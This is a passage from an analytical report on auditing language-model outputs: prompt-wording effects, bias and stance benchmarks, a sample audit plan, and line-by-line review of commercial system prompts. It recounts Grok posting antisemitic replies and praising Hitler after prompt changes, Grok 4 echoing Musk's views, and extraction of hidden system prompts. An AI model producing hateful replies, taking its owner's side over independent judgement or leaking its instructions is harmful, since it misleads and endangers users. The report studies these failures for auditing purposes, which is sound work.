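| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 39 | 24 |

Asking for accuracy made the summaries worse on this measure in every model except Claude. In the table, the average share of summaries with a generalised conclusion rises from 53% to 64%, and only DeepSeek's share comes close to doubling. Peters and Chin-Yee report that asking for accuracy made such a conclusion about twice as likely, but they base this on an odds ratio of 1.90. Odds are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't, so a rise from 50% to 65.5% multiplies them by 1.9. The 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio is also wide, from 1.11 to 3.26.

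The result also depends heavily on verb tense. Claims about whole categories are in the present tense by definition, and recommendations usually are. In the detailed figures for the older models, the number of summaries that became generalised equals the number that moved from the past tense to the present, under every prompt. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, the accuracy prompt raised that number from 23 to 33 out of 200. The number of summaries that introduced a claim about a whole category stayed at 31, and for GPT-4 Turbo it fell from 51 to 47. Recommendations became more common but remained rare. In these two models, asking for accuracy mostly produced more present-tense summaries, which is a milder fault than the headline result suggests.

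Peters and Chin-Yee compare the effect to telling someone not to think of a pink elephant, but they warn against treating models like people. A simpler possibility is that the accuracy prompt led to longer summaries. A single present-tense conclusion counts against the whole summary, so longer summaries have more chances to fail.

The prompt was not the main cause of generalised conclusions in most models. With the simple prompt, Llama 3.3 generalised in 89% of its summaries, and repeated tests of several models gave similar results, so this is a bias rather than random variation. For full medical articles, the odds of a generalised conclusion were almost five times as high in the models' summaries as in those experts wrote for a medical journal's news service. Lowering the temperature from 0.7 to 0 cut the odds by 76%. A screener who dropped the accuracy prompt because of DeepSeek's results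 might lose a prompt that helps Claude, although Claude's fall from 31 to 24 could be due to chance.

### Missing information and the wording of a question

Ni and colleagues studied questions about mental health, where an omission can be as harmful as an error. They generated 2,075 questions by combining details of the user, a clinical topic, a situation and an emotional tone such as "hopeless" or "ashamed". GPT-4o turned each combination into a message, and Llama 3.3 answered it. Annotators found false or invented content in 6.5% of the answers and missing clinical or safety information in 13.2%.

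Of the answers to questions about crisis and suicide, 36.2% were missing information, but only 4.3% contained false content. A screener who checked only for false claims would have ranked this topic among the safer ones. The share with missing information was high partly because the annotators applied a stricter standard, expecting an answer about self-harm to mention crisis services even if the user had not asked for them.

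To find out what in a question led to failure, the team matched failed cases with successful ones on three of the four elements and compared the fourth. Only the situation showed reliable differences. It averaged 22 words in cases with missing information and 13 in their matches, and the failed cases also had harder vocabulary and more ambiguous pronouns. The abstract lists both the situation and tone as causes, but the support for tone comes from a separate model that predicted failures, and the matched comparison did not confirm it.

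The matched comparison can't rule out an effect of tone either. It also found no reliable effect of topic, although questions about crisis and suicide made up 8% of the set and accounted for 22% of the answers with missing information. If it missed a difference that large, it could easily have missed a smaller one. These variations all change the request or add a cue, so they don't show what a neutral rewording would do.

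In another comparison, GPT-4o scored failed questions as highly ambiguous on a scale from 0 to 3. To check such scores, the team had two people rate 100 pairs of questions, and the two came within one point of each other 78% of the time. Random ratings would do so 62.5% of the time, so the scores are rough, but the examples are still useful. For the failed question "How long does depression last?", the suggested repair was to specify a depressive episode and the group of people concerned. Those details make the question longer, so writing clearly sometimes takes more words.

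Asking for brevity could make a text more accurate, because it would contain fewer claims that might be wrong, or less accurate, because it would have less room for qualifications. For example, shortening "The tram cut journey times on weekdays in its first month" to "The tram cut journey times" makes the claim broader. Karinshak and colleagues counted texts without facts as accurate. A test of brevity that did the same would give a prompt a higher score for producing text with no facts.

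A model may accept, correct or ignore a false premise. Suppose a prompt says "Describe how the tram line has run since it opened in 2019", but the year is wrong. If the answer repeats the year, the error comes from the prompt, and the author should correct the year and keep the rest of the prompt. The training documents that Sutradhar and Roger created show how thoroughly a model can adopt a false premise when the prompt asks for it, but an ordinary user who states one confidently has not asked the model to pretend. *Epistemic Stance Flexibility Probing* found that confident claims from users led models to take a position more often, but its measure did not distinguish positions that agreed with the user from those that corrected a mistake.

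### Whether the flags occur together

None of these studies measures repetition, official tone and false claims in the same outputs, so how often they occur together is unknown. Under Peters and Chin-Yee's markers, authority and overgeneralisation are linked partly by definition, because a confident present-tense claim counts towards both. Repetition and falsehood are not linked in this way, since a model that gives the same correct date a thousand times is repetitive but accurate. *Verbalized Sampling* also reports that asking for more varied answers did not reduce factual accuracy in its tests.

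Fixing one problem can introduce another. When Mozo Quesada and colleagues banned overused names, they got stories full of invented names. A screener who replaced a stiff prompt with a chattier one could lose caveats along with the stiffness.

Checking for repetition, official tone and false claims would miss some of the worst outputs. Ni and colleagues point out that when an answer omits safety information, its coherence and empathy can make the omission hard for a distressed reader to notice. A slanted text can read just as well. Ten descriptions of the tram line could each praise a different feature in lively, informal language, with every fact correct, and all leave out that it went over budget.

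## What an audit of prompts must measure

An audit measures how a model writes across all the prompts that people might reasonably use, including the bad ones, whereas screening can stop at the first prompt that works. The auditor first defines a population of prompts, such as every request for a tram description that a council's staff typed last year, then samples from it by a rule that doesn't depend on the output and reports the results for every prompt in the sample. If one prompt produces ten lively descriptions that all leave out overspending on the tram, an audit can show whether other wordings leave it out too.

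### One prompt is one observation

The reasoning comes from generalizability theory, which psychologists developed for testing people. A pupil's essay mark depends on the pupil, the essay question and the examiner. The school could have set another question or used another examiner, so the mark is one of many the pupil could have received. Psychologists call the question and the examiner facets of the test. The universe score is the pupil's average mark over all acceptable questions and examiners.

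Prompt wording is a facet in the same sense. Asking about 200 different towns with one template gives 200 observations of towns but only one of wording.

In *BiAxisBias*, Gan, Dong and Li (2026) applied this idea to tests for social stereotypes. They collected 200 stereotyped statements, 20 in each of ten categories such as age, religion and disability. They put each statement to eight models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash, through 401 templates, which gave 641,600 responses. One template was a plain question about whether the model agreed. The other 400 were split evenly among 20 conditions, each of which changed one thing about the plain question: the task (such as completing a sentence), the source of the belief (such as the media), the model's role (such as a policy maker) or the tone (such as indignation).

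A separate test changed only the wording of the request, as in "Do you agree with this statement?" and "Is this a statement you agree with?" With five wordings at temperature 0, the answer changed at least once for 17.1% of the 1,600 pairs of model and statement. But five wordings give an answer more chances to change than a few repeats would, so Gan and colleagues also compared equal numbers of wordings and identical calls on a subset of 320 pairs. On average, 10.5% of the answers changed across three wordings and 6.3% changed across three identical calls, so more than half of the apparent effect of wording would have occurred without any rewording.

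The remaining difference is 4.25 percentage points. Its 95% interval is 1.0 to 7.5 points if the 320 pairs are treated as independent, but −2.4 to 11.1 points if the calculation also allows for the small number of models and statements. This is good evidence of a modest effect in these tests, but only weak evidence about models in general.

### Why breadth matters more than the number of outputs

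Gan and colleagues then simulated audits limited to 200 responses per model. They used the 360 templates from the 18 conditions in which a model had to make a clear choice. They drew 10,000 simulated audits of each kind from the existing responses and measured how far the results fell from each model's average over all 72,000 combinations of template and statement.

| Source of the 200 responses | Average error, in points | Pairs of models in the wrong order |
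|---|---|---|
| One template, with all 200 statements | 10.63 | 20.6% |
| Random combinations of template and statement | 1.86 | 4.8% |
| One template from each of the 18 conditions, with 11 or 12 statements each | 1.75 | 5.5% |

The last row is a stratified sample, in which the auditor divides the population into groups and draws from every group. Its error was only slightly lower than that of random sampling, and it was slightly worse at ranking the models. A random sample of 200 already contains about 11 responses from each condition, so stratifying could correct little. The stratified sample also used only 18 templates, while a random sample would include about 150. An auditor who stratified by condition and used a new template for each response would probably do at least as well as with either method.

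The advantage of breadth follows from a standard formula in survey sampling. If n outputs come in groups of m per template, they are worth only as much as a smaller number of independent outputs:

effective number = n / (1 + (m − 1) × s)

Here s is the share of the variance between individual outputs that comes from differences between templates. If every output has its own template, m is 1 and the effective number equals n. If all outputs share one template, m equals n, and the effective number cannot rise much above 1/s. The errors that Gan and colleagues measured imply that 200 responses to one template gave about as much information as six random ones. That puts s at roughly 16%, so thousands more statements would hardly have reduced the errors.

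Random sampling turned the effect of wording into ordinary sampling error. If a model gives a stereotyped answer in a fraction p of its responses, a score based on 200 independent responses has an average error of about 0.8 × √(p(1 − p)/200). Averaged over the eight models' reference scores, which range from 4% to 26%, this formula predicts an error of 1.87 percentage points, and the measured error was 1.86.

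Gan and colleagues stress that the reference score is not the true measure of a model's bias. They chose the 18 conditions and weighted them equally, including ones few users would create, such as asking a chatbot to answer as a military expert. The simulated audits also drew on the same responses as the reference. An audit that covers all 18 conditions can't miss any of them, but its small error doesn't show how accurate it would be for conditions outside that set.

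The 10.63-point figure is also a poor estimate of the effect of neutral rewording, because the conditions include different tasks, roles and tones. In one task, the model had to choose which of two people in a scenario fitted a description. None of that task's 200 prompts asked whether the model agreed with the stereotype. In a small pilot with five selected statements and three models, the models rejected the stereotype all 15 times when asked directly but picked the stereotyped option in 14 of 15 forced choices, so an average over both kinds of question is hard to interpret.

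### Stating what the test is meant to measure

An audit can use a broad sample of prompts and still measure the wrong thing. Goldfarb-Tarrant, Ungless and colleagues (2023), in *This Prompt is Measuring &lt;MASK&gt;*, reviewed 90 tests of bias from 77 papers. They argue that a test's designers must state and connect the concern behind the test, the output they would want from a good model, and how the test detects a departure from that output.

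For example, a test might ask a model to fill the blank in "People who came from ___ are pirates". The test's designers could call the model biased if it gives Somalia a higher probability than Austria, or they could accept a difference because Austria has no coast. They can choose either standard, but readers need to know which one they chose.

In 11% of the tests, Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues could not tell what bias the designers were studying, and in 22% they could not tell what a good result would be. About a quarter of the tests looked for more negative language about marginalised groups, a method that misses stereotypes that sound like praise, such as the idea that Asian people are good at maths. Two-thirds used prompts written by the researchers or their colleagues in the field, and few of these researchers had anyone else evaluate the prompts. The models in the review are old,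 but using a newer model would not fix an unclear test.

Gan and colleagues found a similar problem when they asked models for both a choice and a reason. One prompt asked GPT-OSS 20B to fill in "man" or "woman" in a sentence about who is better suited to careers in science and technology. The model chose "man" but explained that the sentence was an inaccurate stereotype. In 31.2% of 7,959 responses, the choice matched the stereotype while the explanation did not endorse it, and the reverse happened in 3.0%. Counting only the choices would therefore show far more bias than counting only the explanations. The right measure depends on whether the designers care about the answers a model gives when it has to pick one or the views it expresses.

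The same applies to the red flags. "Too favourable to the tram line" could mean that a text contains more praise than criticism, or that it leaves out known problems. A fair description of an excellent tram line would be flagged under the first definition but not the second.

### Templates drawn from real use

Röttger, Hinck and colleagues (2026), in *IssueBench*, built the largest set of prompts for measuring political leanings in model-written texts. They avoided inventing the requests by taking them from people's conversations with chatbots:

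1. They began with 1.77 million opening messages from five public collections. Simple filters and GPT-4 narrowed these to about 32,100 English prompts related to political issues.
2. Software grouped similar prompts into 396 clusters. The team removed spam, very toxic prompts and other unsuitable clusters, and took one issue from each of the remaining 212, such as the legalization of marijuana.
3. GPT-4 picked out about 8,700 prompts that asked for help with writing. Four graduate students replaced the issue in each with a blank and removed words that took a side, but left everything else alone, including spelling mistakes. One of the results was "write me a poeem about ___".
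4. The team combined the 3,916 unique templates with the 212 issues. Each issue had a neutral, a positive and a negative version, as in "capitalism", "capitalism being good" and "capitalism being bad". This gave 2,490,576 prompts.

The team ran 1,000 of the templates on ten models, including GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.1, DeepSeek-v3 and Grok-3-mini, all older than today's leading models. A language model rated each response on a five-point scale from entirely in favour to entirely against, or marked it as a refusal.

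Röttger and colleagues counted a model as having a consistent stance on an issue only if at least half of its responses to the neutral version, across all templates, had the same label. All ten models met this standard on more than 70% of the 212 issues. GPT-4o-mini met it on 180 issues; it was neutral on 69 of these and leaned one way on the other 111.

The rule is rather crude. If 45% of the responses are entirely in favour and another 45% mostly in favour, the model has no stance under the rule, although 90% of the responses are at least mostly in favour. If 51% are neutral and the rest hostile, the model counts as neutral. The full distribution of labels is more informative than the count of issues.

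Some consistent stances are desirable. About 25 of the issues concern crimes or hateful ideologies, and GPT-4o-mini almost always wrote against domestic violence and racism. But it was just as one-sided in favour of gender-inclusive language and lower carbon emissions, which are contested in the United States. On 17 of the 20 issues with matching data from a voting website, the models' stances were closer to those of Democratic voters than to those of Republican voters. The website's users are volunteers and the 20 issues may not be typical, so this comparison is weaker than the finding that the stances are consistent.

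Users could usually override a model's stance by asking for a positive or negative text. GPT-4o-mini wrote consistently positive texts on 167 issues when asked to, and consistently negative ones on 197. These texts often still mentioned the other side.

These results limit what screening can achieve. A lean that appears under most of 1,000 templates will probably appear under another neutral wording too, so a user who wants a different stance would have to ask for it explicitly. Switching models would rarely help either, because the ten models produced text with very similar stances on nearly every issue. The largest differences concerned Chinese politics, where text from the Qwen models and DeepSeek-v3 was more favourable to China's political system than text from the other models.

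*Deep and shallow biases in language models* (2026) describes a check that takes less work for a single question, which is to ask it 30 times directly and 30 times inside a new scenario. When asked to choose a random popular butterfly, one model picked the monarch every time. In one of the new scenarios, the model has to choose a well-known butterfly for a birthday invitation. If the preference persists across such changes, it comes more from the model than from the wording. However, the invitation also changes the request slightly, since a colourful butterfly suits it.

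### Real and constructed prompts

Prompts from real users cover political topics unevenly. Chalkidis (2026), in *Templated or fully synthetic?*, searched chat logs for requests on six political topics and sorted them by topic, task and the user's stance. Only seven of the 54 combinations had more than 50 prompts, and only four prompts were about the recent conflict of the United States and Israel with Iran. An auditor who needs even coverage therefore has to construct prompts, either by filling in templates or by having a model write each prompt from scratch.

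Chalkidis tried both, using 50 templates and 50 prompts written by Claude Opus 4.8 for each combination. Three model judges then scored the responses from −2 to 2, where 0 is neutral. The table shows some of GPT 5.4 mini's average scores on requests meant to be neutral. Negative scores mean the responses lean towards urgent climate action or more open immigration, and positive scores on the war mean they lean towards Ukraine.

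| Topic | Task | Filled templates | Prompts written by a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Climate change | Information | −1.63 | −0.39 |
| Climate change | Writing | −1.56 | −0.06 |
| Russia–Ukraine war | Information | 0.79 | 0.06 |
| Russia–Ukraine war | Writing | 1.36 | 0.02 |
| Immigration | Information | 0.00 | −0.02 |
| Immigration | Writing | −0.46 | 0.00 |

Across all 18 neutral combinations, the average distance from neutral was 0.48 with templates and 0.07 with model-written prompts. Climate change and the war in Ukraine account for 85% of the gap. Chalkidis blames the phrases that filled the blanks, such as "the Russian invasion and action in Ukraine", which a model can interpret as criticism of Russia. In generalizability theory, the inserted phrase is another facet. An audit that uses the same phrase in 50 templates samples 50 templates but only one phrase.

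This is a good reason to vary the inserted phrases, but it doesn't show that templates always exaggerate a lean. Chalkidis wrote new phrases for the study, and many of the neutral phrases in *IssueBench*, such as "capitalism", only name the topic. Chalkidis did not run the real users' prompts through the models, because there were too few, so nobody knows which method is closer to ordinary use. Claude, which was instructed to write neutral requests, may have asked for balance more often than people do.

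The model-written prompts at least looked realistic. Three people ranked sets of three prompts by how likely a person was to have typed them, with 1 as the most likely. The average rank was 1.25 for real prompts, 1.26 for model-written ones and 1.53 for filled templates, though they often disagreed. An audit of one company's work can avoid most of this problem by using the company's own past prompts.

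### A worked plan for one writing task

Suppose a travel publisher needs a paragraph on public transport in each of 5,000 towns. Its local editors write their own prompts, and each prompt includes a sheet of checked facts about the town. The publisher worries that the paragraphs will make transport seem better than the facts justify. It defines a good paragraph as one that mentions every serious problem on the sheet, says nothing false and doesn't sound like a council announcement. Figures in this plan are invented unless they have a named source.

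The auditor starts with every distinct prompt the editors wrote for this task in the past year, say 900, and turns each into a template by replacing the town and its facts with blanks. Messing requires that the variants in such a study share a task, inserted content and answer format, so the auditor excludes prompts that asked for a list or a full article. The auditor writes down this rule before generating any text. Prompts with cues, such as "write a welcoming paragraph", stay in because editors use them, but the auditor labels them and reports them separately. The auditor then draws 250 templates at random.

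**The outputs.** The audit covers the publisher's current model and one possible replacement, both at the settings the editors use. It has two parts.

| Part | Templates | Towns | Runs | Models | Outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot | 20 | 10, each used with every template | 2 | 2 | 800 |
| Main sample | 250 | 250, one per template | 1 | 2 | 500 |
| Total | | | | | 1,300 |

The pilot shows how much of the variation comes from templates, towns, their interaction and chance. The main sample estimates how often each fault occurs across the editors' prompts. It uses one output per template because adding templates improves the estimate more than repeating them. Röttger and colleagues found that 250 templates with one response each would have given nearly the same results as their 1,000 templates with five, with a twentieth of the responses. Messing compared ways to allocate a fixed number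 of calls on a multiple-choice test, and running every question three times gave 1.6 to 2.4 times as much error as allocating the calls based on a pilot.

If templates account for 5% of the variance, 250 outputs from five templates would give an estimate about as precise as 72 independent outputs would. For a fault that occurs half the time, the margin of error would be about 12 percentage points, compared with six for 250 independent outputs. If the pilot shows that templates account for a much smaller share of the variance, the auditor can use fewer of them.

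The main sample can't show which template is best. Żatuchin (2026), in *The Dice Roll Method*, gives a rule for that purpose. Let T be the variance between templates, R the remaining variance and n the number of outputs per template. The reliability of the differences between templates is

G = T / (T + R/n)

A common target is 0.8, which requires n = 4R/T. If templates account for 5% of the variance, each template needs 4 × 95/5 = 76 outputs. All 250 templates then need 19,000, nearly four times as many paragraphs as the publisher needs.

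Żatuchin's own data, on the brands that models recommend, show the same contrast. With five runs each, G was 0.96 for 250 different questions but only 0.27 for five versions of one question, with an interval from 0 to 0.52. These figures call for some caution, because Żatuchin's company sells a product based on the method, and the first version of the paper included results from synthetic data that Żatuchin has since withdrawn. The rule doesn't depend on these figures, because it follows from the definition of G.

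Software measures repetition within and across the texts, and readers or judges mark official tone, false claims and omitted problems. The auditor reports each flag rate separately for each model, with a 95% interval calculated for 250 outputs by Wilson's method, which also works for rare faults.

| Faulty outputs | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0–1.5% |
| 5 | 2% | 0.9–4.6% |
| 30 | 12% | 8.5–16.6% |
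| 125 | 50% | 43.8–56.2% |

Even if the sample contains no faulty paragraphs, about 75 of the 5,000 could still be faulty. If the publisher can't accept that many, it needs to check a larger sample or every paragraph.

The auditor scores the stance of each paragraph on the five-point scale from *IssueBench* and reports the share of paragraphs at each point. To conclude that most of a model's paragraphs are favourable, the auditor needs at least 141 favourable ones out of 250, because with 140 the confidence interval still includes 50%. The auditor also compares the stance with the fact sheets, because a favourable paragraph worries the publisher if half the town's buses don't run, but not if the town has good transport.

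Three model judges score all 1,300 outputs, and the majority decides. The auditor picks judges from developers whose models are not under test, as Chalkidis did. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) shows that when a model does the scoring, part of the error does not shrink as the test gets more items. Adding judges can reduce that part. In Messing's safety test, moving from one prompt and one judge to three of each roughly halved the standard error, at nine times the cost. Using five prompts, three judges and eight repeats cost 120 times as much and lowered the standard error by only another 5%.

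Judges that agree can still share a mistake, so two people also read 200 random texts from the main sample without seeing the prompt, the model or the judges' scores. At three minutes per text, this takes 20 hours in all. Suppose the judges flag 20% of the main sample as official-sounding. In the 200 texts, the readers agree with 28 of the 40 flags (70%), and find eight official-sounding texts among the 160 that the judges passed (5%). The corrected rate is

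0.20 × 0.70 + 0.80 × 0.05 = 18%

Most of the uncertainty comes from the eight missed texts. The true rate of misses among passed texts could be from about 3% to 10%, which alone moves the corrected figure by several points.

Two readers are better than one because people also disagree. Gan and colleagues had two people judge whether each of 64 deliberately difficult explanations supported a stereotype, and they agreed on 54. The majority vote of three model judges matched the final human labels for 76% of the difficult explanations and 93% of ordinary ones. If the publisher's readers often disagree about what sounds official, the definition needs improving before anyone reports a rate.

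The auditor keeps a log of every prompt, output and score, including refusals and texts that broke off. The log also lists each prompt the auditor excluded from the population and the rule for excluding it. If the publisher later bans some templates, the auditor reports the flag rates with and without them, so readers can see how much of any improvement came from the ban.

The auditor records the exact version of each model and reruns the same 250 prompts after every update, which adds 250 outputs per model. Żatuchin warns that a provider can change how it runs a model without changing the version name, so a retest every few months is sensible even if the provider has announced no update. A retest of this size detects only large changes. If 12% of the paragraphs were faulty before an update, the rate would have to rise to about 21% for the retest to have an 80% chance of detecting the increase.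 To detect smaller changes, the publisher can combine the results of several retests or draw more templates from the remaining 650.

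## Reviewing the hidden instructions in commercial products

The travel publisher's editors write hundreds of different prompts, so a bad one spoils only some of the paragraphs, but a chatbot's system prompt goes into every conversation in the product. If the product handles a million conversations a day and one line of the prompt causes a fault in one in a thousand, about 1,000 conversations a day will have that fault.

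Reading the prompt looks like an efficient way to prevent this, but it can replace testing only if a reader can tell what a line will make the model do. A tester would need about 3,000 outputs for a 95% chance of seeing such a fault, while a 30,000-character system prompt takes less than half an hour to read.

### The Grok incident of July 2025

Elon Musk's company xAI makes the chatbot Grok. Users of X, Musk's social network, can tag Grok in a post and get a public reply. Its system prompt had already caused trouble twice in 2025, as Czopek (2025) recounts in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, an article for the fact-checking site PolitiFact. In February, Grok told users that it had instructions to ignore sources accusing Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. In May, it brought up "white genocide" in South Africa when people asked about baseball or taxes. xAI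 blamed an unauthorised change to the prompt, and Neowin's *Criticism leads xAI to open source Grok system prompts* (2025) adds that the change had bypassed the company's review process. xAI promised stricter controls and began publishing Grok's prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code.

The July incident began at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on the 7th, according to xAI's own account in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025). An update to the software around the model added a set of outdated instructions to Grok's input. xAI later blamed three of them:

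- Grok tells it like it is and is "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct".
- Grok should understand the tone, context and language of a post and reflect them in its response.
- Grok should reply "just like a human", keep the reply engaging and not repeat what the post already contains.

The next day, Grok wrote that people with surnames like Steinberg "keep popping up in extreme leftist activism". A user asked which 20th-century figure would deal best with "this problem", and Grok named Adolf Hitler. When asked why, it described rounding people up and sending them to camps. It also called itself "MechaHitler".

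The update was live for 16 hours, until about 3 p.m. Pacific time on 8 July. xAI says it noticed the replies that morning, so it needed at least three hours to stop them. To find the cause, it removed parts of the prompt and checked whether the behaviour changed, a method called ablation. It concluded that the three lines had led Grok to put an engaging reply ahead of its values and to echo hateful views already in a thread. xAI removed the outdated code, restructured the system and promised to publish the new prompt.

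### What outsiders could check

xAI also called the cause "independent of the underlying language model", in a statement quoted in KOST 103.5's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025). This is plausible as an explanation of why Grok's behaviour changed overnight. It doesn't show that the model played no part, since another model might have responded to the same three lines with nothing worse than rude jokes. Experts who spoke to Czopek thought that Grok's training, partly on posts from X, had probably contributed as well as its instructions.

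Outsiders had first suspected different instructions. Shortly before the incident, xAI had changed the published prompt to tell Grok to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media are biased and not to shy away from "politically incorrect" claims if they are well substantiated. On the morning of 8 July, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025) reported in *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt* that users had noticed a shift to the right, and that Lucas Hansen of the nonprofit CivAI attributed the shift to this change. The published change and the outdated lines came so close together that timing alone can't separate their effects.

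The new instructions still encouraged politically incorrect claims backed by empirical evidence, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"*. If Grok stopped praising Hitler with that line in place, the line was probably not enough to cause the praise. But xAI had also replaced the model with Grok 4 on 9 July, which could explain any change.

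The Decoder traces the affair to Musk's efforts to build his political views into Grok. That is an inference about motive, which a prompt's wording can't establish. Musk attributed the affair to Grok being "too compliant to user prompts". *xAI apologizes for Grok's extremist antisemitic posts*, from the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, notes that the historian Angus Johnston rejected the idea that users had simply manipulated Grok. Engadget reports that some of the Nazi references came without any prompting.

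In *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, the programmer Simon Willison reported that the line about not being afraid to offend appeared nowhere in xAI's published prompt history. Even a careful reader of every published version would have missed it. Willison recommended that xAI update its public collection automatically whenever a new prompt goes into use.

Grok 4 soon showed problems that even its complete prompt might not have revealed. When users asked for its surname, it searched the web, found a meme about the July incident and answered "MechaHitler". When they asked what it thought about a topic, it sometimes searched for the opinions of Musk or xAI. Willison (2025) quotes xAI's explanation that the model reasoned it should align itself with the company. To correct this behaviour, xAI then added lines to the prompt, including one telling Grok to rely on independent analysis.

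### How AISPA scores instructions

In *AISPA* (July 2026), Lin, Zhu and colleagues proposed a method for reviewing system prompts line by line. A reviewer scores each instruction on whichever of eight dimensions it concerns, giving +1 if it protects users and −1 if it works against them. Each dimension draws on articles of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. The examples in the table are shortened and paraphrased from real prompts.

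| Dimension | Protective instruction | Problematic instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Never imply that you have a human body | Never say you are an AI language model |
| Truthfulness | Never lie or make things up | Ignore a command that makes no sense, and don't tell the user |
| Privacy | Tell users when others will see their data | Work users' information into replies without explanation |
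| Safety of actions | Never suggest harmful commands | Assume a command worked even if the expected output is missing |
| User control | Do only what the user asked | Steer the conversation in a new direction unasked |
| Unsafe requests | Put safety rules above users' requests | Enforce no additional content policies |
| Harm prevention | If a user mentions distress, address it instead of giving the requested information | Refuse to discuss emotional topics or offer support |
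| Fairness | Adapt to the user's tone while staying polite and neutral | Say anything, even if it is offensive or unkind |

Reviewers skip instructions that merely make the product work, such as "Use the memory tool to store user preferences", but they do score instructions like "never store sensitive information in memory".

The labelling had three rounds:

1. Claude Opus 4.6 read each prompt once per dimension and proposed labels. Its instructions told it to include doubtful cases, because people would check them.
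2. Six trained annotators divided the prompts among themselves. They rejected labels that the text did not support and added any that Claude had missed.
3. Three experts reviewed what was left. A problematic label survived only if all three agreed.

The abstract reports 3,249 instructions from 88 commercial products, but the final set has 2,420 labels on 1,818 passages. The larger number probably includes candidates that people later rejected. Only 74 of the final labels (3%) are problematic, but they appear in 34 of the 88 products (38.6%, which the abstract rounds to 40%). All but one product had at least one protective instruction, and 21 (24%) had one on every dimension.

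Problematic instructions most often concerned user control, and 18% of products had at least one instruction that violated it. Many of these instructions told coding assistants and other agents to carry out a plan without asking the user to confirm it. Some people want agents to work this way, so labelling such instructions problematic depends on a judgement about what serves users.

The share of products with a problematic instruction also depends on what the experts counted as problematic. They classed another 29 passages, from 15 products, as a grey area. One passage was an instruction never to end the conversation or suggest ending it, although the published examples of problematic instructions include a very similar line. Counting every grey passage as problematic could have raised the share to as much as 56%.

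### How reliable the labels and the prompts are

The annotators' agreement score of 0.933 is less reassuring than it sounds. It comes from a training exercise in which all six labelled the same 20 passages. If those passages had the same mix as the final set, there was a better-than-even chance that none of them was problematic. Labels this lopsided also produce agreement by luck. Two people who each marked 97% of passages protective at random would agree on

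0.97² + 0.03² ≈ 94%

of them. If 0.933 is a plain rate of agreement on whether an instruction was protective or problematic, it is no better than this. After the exercise each annotator worked on different prompts, and the experts reached their decisions together, so there is no measure of how often people would independently agree that an instruction is problematic.

The labelling was also not blind, because Claude's instructions named each product's developer and the annotators' screen grouped prompts by developer. Anthropic, which makes Claude, came out best, averaging 62.3 protective labels and 0.1 problematic ones per product. The human checks make serious favouritism unlikely, but a second model from another company, labelling the prompts without seeing the developers' names, would have been a simple safeguard.

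Lin and colleagues took the prompts from six GitHub collections of leaked or published system prompts. Maintainers of such collections told the team that they extract a prompt in several separate chats and check that the text stays the same, since a model may make up a prompt when asked for it. The team also looked for another version of each product's prompt in the other collections. It found one for 50 of the 88 prompts and had nothing to compare for the other 38. Of the 50, 22 matched by more than 70%. Differences in date and in how much of the prompt people extracted could explain many of the poor matches.

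The sample probably favours products whose prompts are easy to extract. It also counts successive versions of one chatbot as separate products, and the 88 entries cover fewer than 50 product names. The 40% figure therefore describes these prompts reasonably well but is a weak estimate for commercial AI products in general.

Between 2024 and late 2025, the average number of protective labels rose from 15.0 to 38.4 per product, which Lin and colleagues interpret as growing attention to users. But the prompts also grew, from about 9,000 characters to more than 30,000, so the number of protective labels per 1,000 characters fell from about 1.7 to at most 1.3. Much of the increase may reflect longer prompts.

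### From a label to an effect

The protective label is based on an instruction's wording, and a model may not follow the instruction. One example in the table is an instruction never to lie or make things up. When Peters and Chin-Yee gave ten models a similar instruction, most of them wrote more overgeneralised summaries than with a plain request. Users may also be protected when an instruction is missing. About 40% of the products had no instruction on handling unsafe requests, but a model that learned to refuse such requests in training may not need one.

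The Grok incident shows how hard it is to predict an instruction's effect from its wording. The line about not being afraid to offend resembles the table's problematic example for fairness, so a reviewer would probably have caught it. The line about reflecting a post's tone is close to the protective example but lacks the words "polite and neutral". The line asking Grok to write like a human resembles instructions that the experts put in the grey area. A reviewer might well have approved the last two lines, including the one that xAI singled out for making Grok follow hateful threads.

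Instructions that seem harmless separately can also cause harm together. Suppose that 1% of a chatbot's replies are hateful when its prompt tells it to match the tone of a post, 1% when the prompt tells it to be engaging, and 20% when the prompt includes both instructions. A reviewer who considers each instruction separately will see little wrong with either. In an ablation test, removing either one cuts the rate from 20% to 1%, so each seems to account for 19 of the 20 points. A prompt with 40 instructions has 780 pairs, too many for anyone to think through. The effect also depends on what users write, because an instruction to match the tone of a post does no harm in a friendly thread.

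Reading a prompt still reveals some faults that testing would miss. Grok's February instruction affected only questions about who spreads misinformation. A tester who never asked such a question would have seen nothing unusual, but anyone who read the prompt would have noticed the instruction immediately. Reading is therefore a good way to find instructions that are plainly against users' interests, even if they rarely apply. It can't replace running the complete prompt on a broad sample of inputs, as in the audit of the travel publisher.

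### Secrecy and confidential review

Developers have two main reasons to keep system prompts private. A published prompt may help attackers write a prompt injection, which is text that tricks a model into following the attacker's instructions instead of the developer's. Publishing a prompt also lets competitors copy work that may have taken months of testing. Lin and colleagues consider both reasons partly legitimate. However, the collections they used are open to anyone, so for many products secrecy mainly keeps the prompt from ordinary users, who are less likely than attackers to look for it.

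Under one proposed compromise, developers would submit their prompts to independent auditors before release. The auditors would check the prompts against common standards, certify those that pass, and send the developer a report on those that fail. The public would see whether a product has a certificate but not the prompt.

This would probably catch blunt instructions, such as one to deny that the chatbot is an AI. It would not have prevented the July incident, in which a software update introduced the outdated lines, unless auditors could also check which text was in use. A certificate would need to apply to one exact version of the complete prompt and lapse when any part changed. For the reasons above, auditors would also need to test the product's output before certifying it.

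### What companies publish and what the rules require

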